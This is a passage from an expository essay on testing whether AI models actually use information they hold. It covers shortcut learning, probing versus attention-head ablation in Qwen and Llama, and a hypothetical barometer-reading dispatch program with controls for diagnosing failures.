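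The signal also had to be hidden from the recursive networks. The fourth powers of 1, 3, 7 and 9 all end in 1, so a network that sees only that last digit cannot recover z. In an earlier version, each visible digit corresponded to a single z, and the recursive networks learned the shortcut too. In another discarded version, the recursive networks failed because what they could see did not determine the right answer.

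This method requires control over training, as did the experiment with search agents and a web-index tag. It can show what kind of rule a system tends to learn when two rules fit equally well, but not which shortcuts a finished system already follows. Copying the digit was reasonable during training, since nothing in the examples favoured the arithmetic. The test was still fair under the second criterion, because the new second number was visible to the networks.

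### Information that is present and information in use

An evaluator with access to a model's internal activity might probe it for a forecast. As with the orbit networks, finding one would not show that the model uses the information. Information that the probe misses could still have an effect.

DECOY gives an example of both problems. A probe that tried to identify which version of the irrelevant detail was in a prompt scored 0.532, barely better than guessing, yet changing that detail altered Qwen's confidence on half of the groups. A second probe, which predicted which groups would be sensitive, scored 0.760. But a classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next word scored 0.727, and there was too little data to tell whether the probe was better, so it may have been detecting general uncertainty. DECOY also added the second probe's pattern, at twice its normal strength,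 to the activity for 30 stable groups, and only 37% became sensitive.

Removing a component is a more direct test of use. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. Mishra and colleagues disabled four heads in Qwen's layer 16 on 20 strongly sensitive groups and measured recovery, the change in the drop divided by the original drop. Recovery, like the adjustment score, should equal 1 if the correction is exactly right.

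The average recovery was 1.87, nearly all of it from a single head. Random disturbances of the same size produced 0.02, and disabling heads in another layer produced 0.37. Accuracy on 40 other groups was 70.0% before and 71.3% after, so the model was not simply damaged. These controls are good evidence that the head helps the irrelevant number affect Qwen's answers.

They do not show that Qwen without the head ignores the number, because a recovery of 1.87 means the effect reversed, and on average the model became more confident when the distracting number was present. Capping each group's recovery at 1 gives an average of 0.97 but hides the reversal. The method also gave no clear result in Llama, where the estimate was 1.75 with a margin of error from −3.5 to 6.7. Recovery, like the adjustment score, is unstable when its denominator is small.

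An equivalent experiment on the dispatch program would be to look for an internal signal that someone has touched the needle, then remove or add that signal and see whether the program's choices change. If the signal is present but changing it doesn't affect the choices, the program has registered the push without using it in its forecast.

### What a failure can mean

Suppose the program keeps waiting after the push, and what it gives up to wait implies a probability of 0.659. It may not have detected the push, it may have a different goal, or it may have no model of how the needle works. The test needs a separate control for each of these explanations.

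To check whether the program detected the push, the evaluator can offer it a second, untouched barometer for a fee. If the charge is 40 for waiting and 100 for a storm, the second barometer saves an average of 1.2 on an ordinary day with a low reading, because it will usually agree with the first. After a push it saves 10.6, because the first reading is now worthless. At a fee of 5, a program that has detected the push and registered what it means should buy the second reading after the push but not after the polishing. If it does so but still gives 0.659 when no second barometer is available, it has failed to use that information in its forecast. If it never buys the second reading, the evaluator needs a simpler check, such as whether it can learn to ring a bell when someone touches the needle. That training should come after the main test, since it would draw attention to the needle.

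The bag of balls is a control that checks whether a program waits too often because of its goal rather than its forecasts. A program that gives extra weight to avoiding storms will also wait too often with the bag, where it needs no model of the weather. If a program waits whatever the cost and the odds, its choices reveal nothing about its forecasts, and the evaluator must find another decision that the program does vary.

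If the program registered the push and treats known odds normally, the evaluator can supply the missing step by telling it that today's reading carries no information. If its probability then falls to 0.3, it can use the base rate and set a cue aside, but it did not infer from the push that it should. If the probability stays at 0.659, the program cannot disregard the needle even when told to. In both cases another trial with more time or reasoning is worthwhile, because a forecaster can have a causal model and act from habit. A program that also fails that trial lacks a usable model of the needle, but it might still respond correctly if the harbour built a breakwater.
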